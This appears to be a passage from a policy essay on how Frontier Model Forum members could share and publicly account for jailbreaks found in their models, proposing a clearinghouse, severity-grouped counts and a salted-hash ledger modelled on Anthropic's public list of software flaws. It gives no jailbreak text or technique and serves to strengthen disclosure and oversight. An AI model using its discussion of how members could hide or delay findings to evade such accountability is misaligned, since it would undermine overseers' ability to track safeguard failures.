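Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask for public figures on how much the Forum's members use its exchange. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would warn all affected developers at once and later publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

A member could manipulate these figures to look generous, for example by reporting one jailbreak as ten, so counts should group findings by severity, perhaps with the Forum's new scale. Counts of failures are harder to use fairly, because a developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that barely looks. Anthropic's fourth break-in, for example, was in test runs that its first search had missed. A consortium should publish how much each member searched as well as what it found.

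Small numbers can also reveal confidential information. If the Forum reported a single warning about a dangerous new ability in the same month that one member postponed a model, journalists would connect the two. Publishing figures yearly would mostly avoid this, but it would take longer to expose a member that had stopped sharing.

#### A public ledger of secret findings

Anthropic's public list of software flaws already combines several of these ideas. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash. But once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

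The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. It also shows how serious the flaw is once Anthropic has told the software's maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry is marked but stays on the list, so the company cannot quietly delete a mistake.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day its entry appeared on the list. An outsider who wants proof of when Anthropic knew about a flaw has to save dated copies of the list.

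Members of the Frontier Model Forum could keep a similar ledger for jailbreaks. Company A would post a hash of the jailbreak's text on 1 March and add the date it warned each other developer. It should add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise an attacker could guess a prompt and check the guess against the hash. If a jailbreak were too dangerous to publish, an independent researcher could privately compare the original text with the hash.

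If A waited until 10 April to warn B, everyone could see the 40-day delay in the ledger without learning how the jailbreak works. But A could still leave the finding off the ledger. To detect this omission, an auditor would have to check A's internal records or notice that A had blocked the jailbreak on its own model weeks before B reported it.
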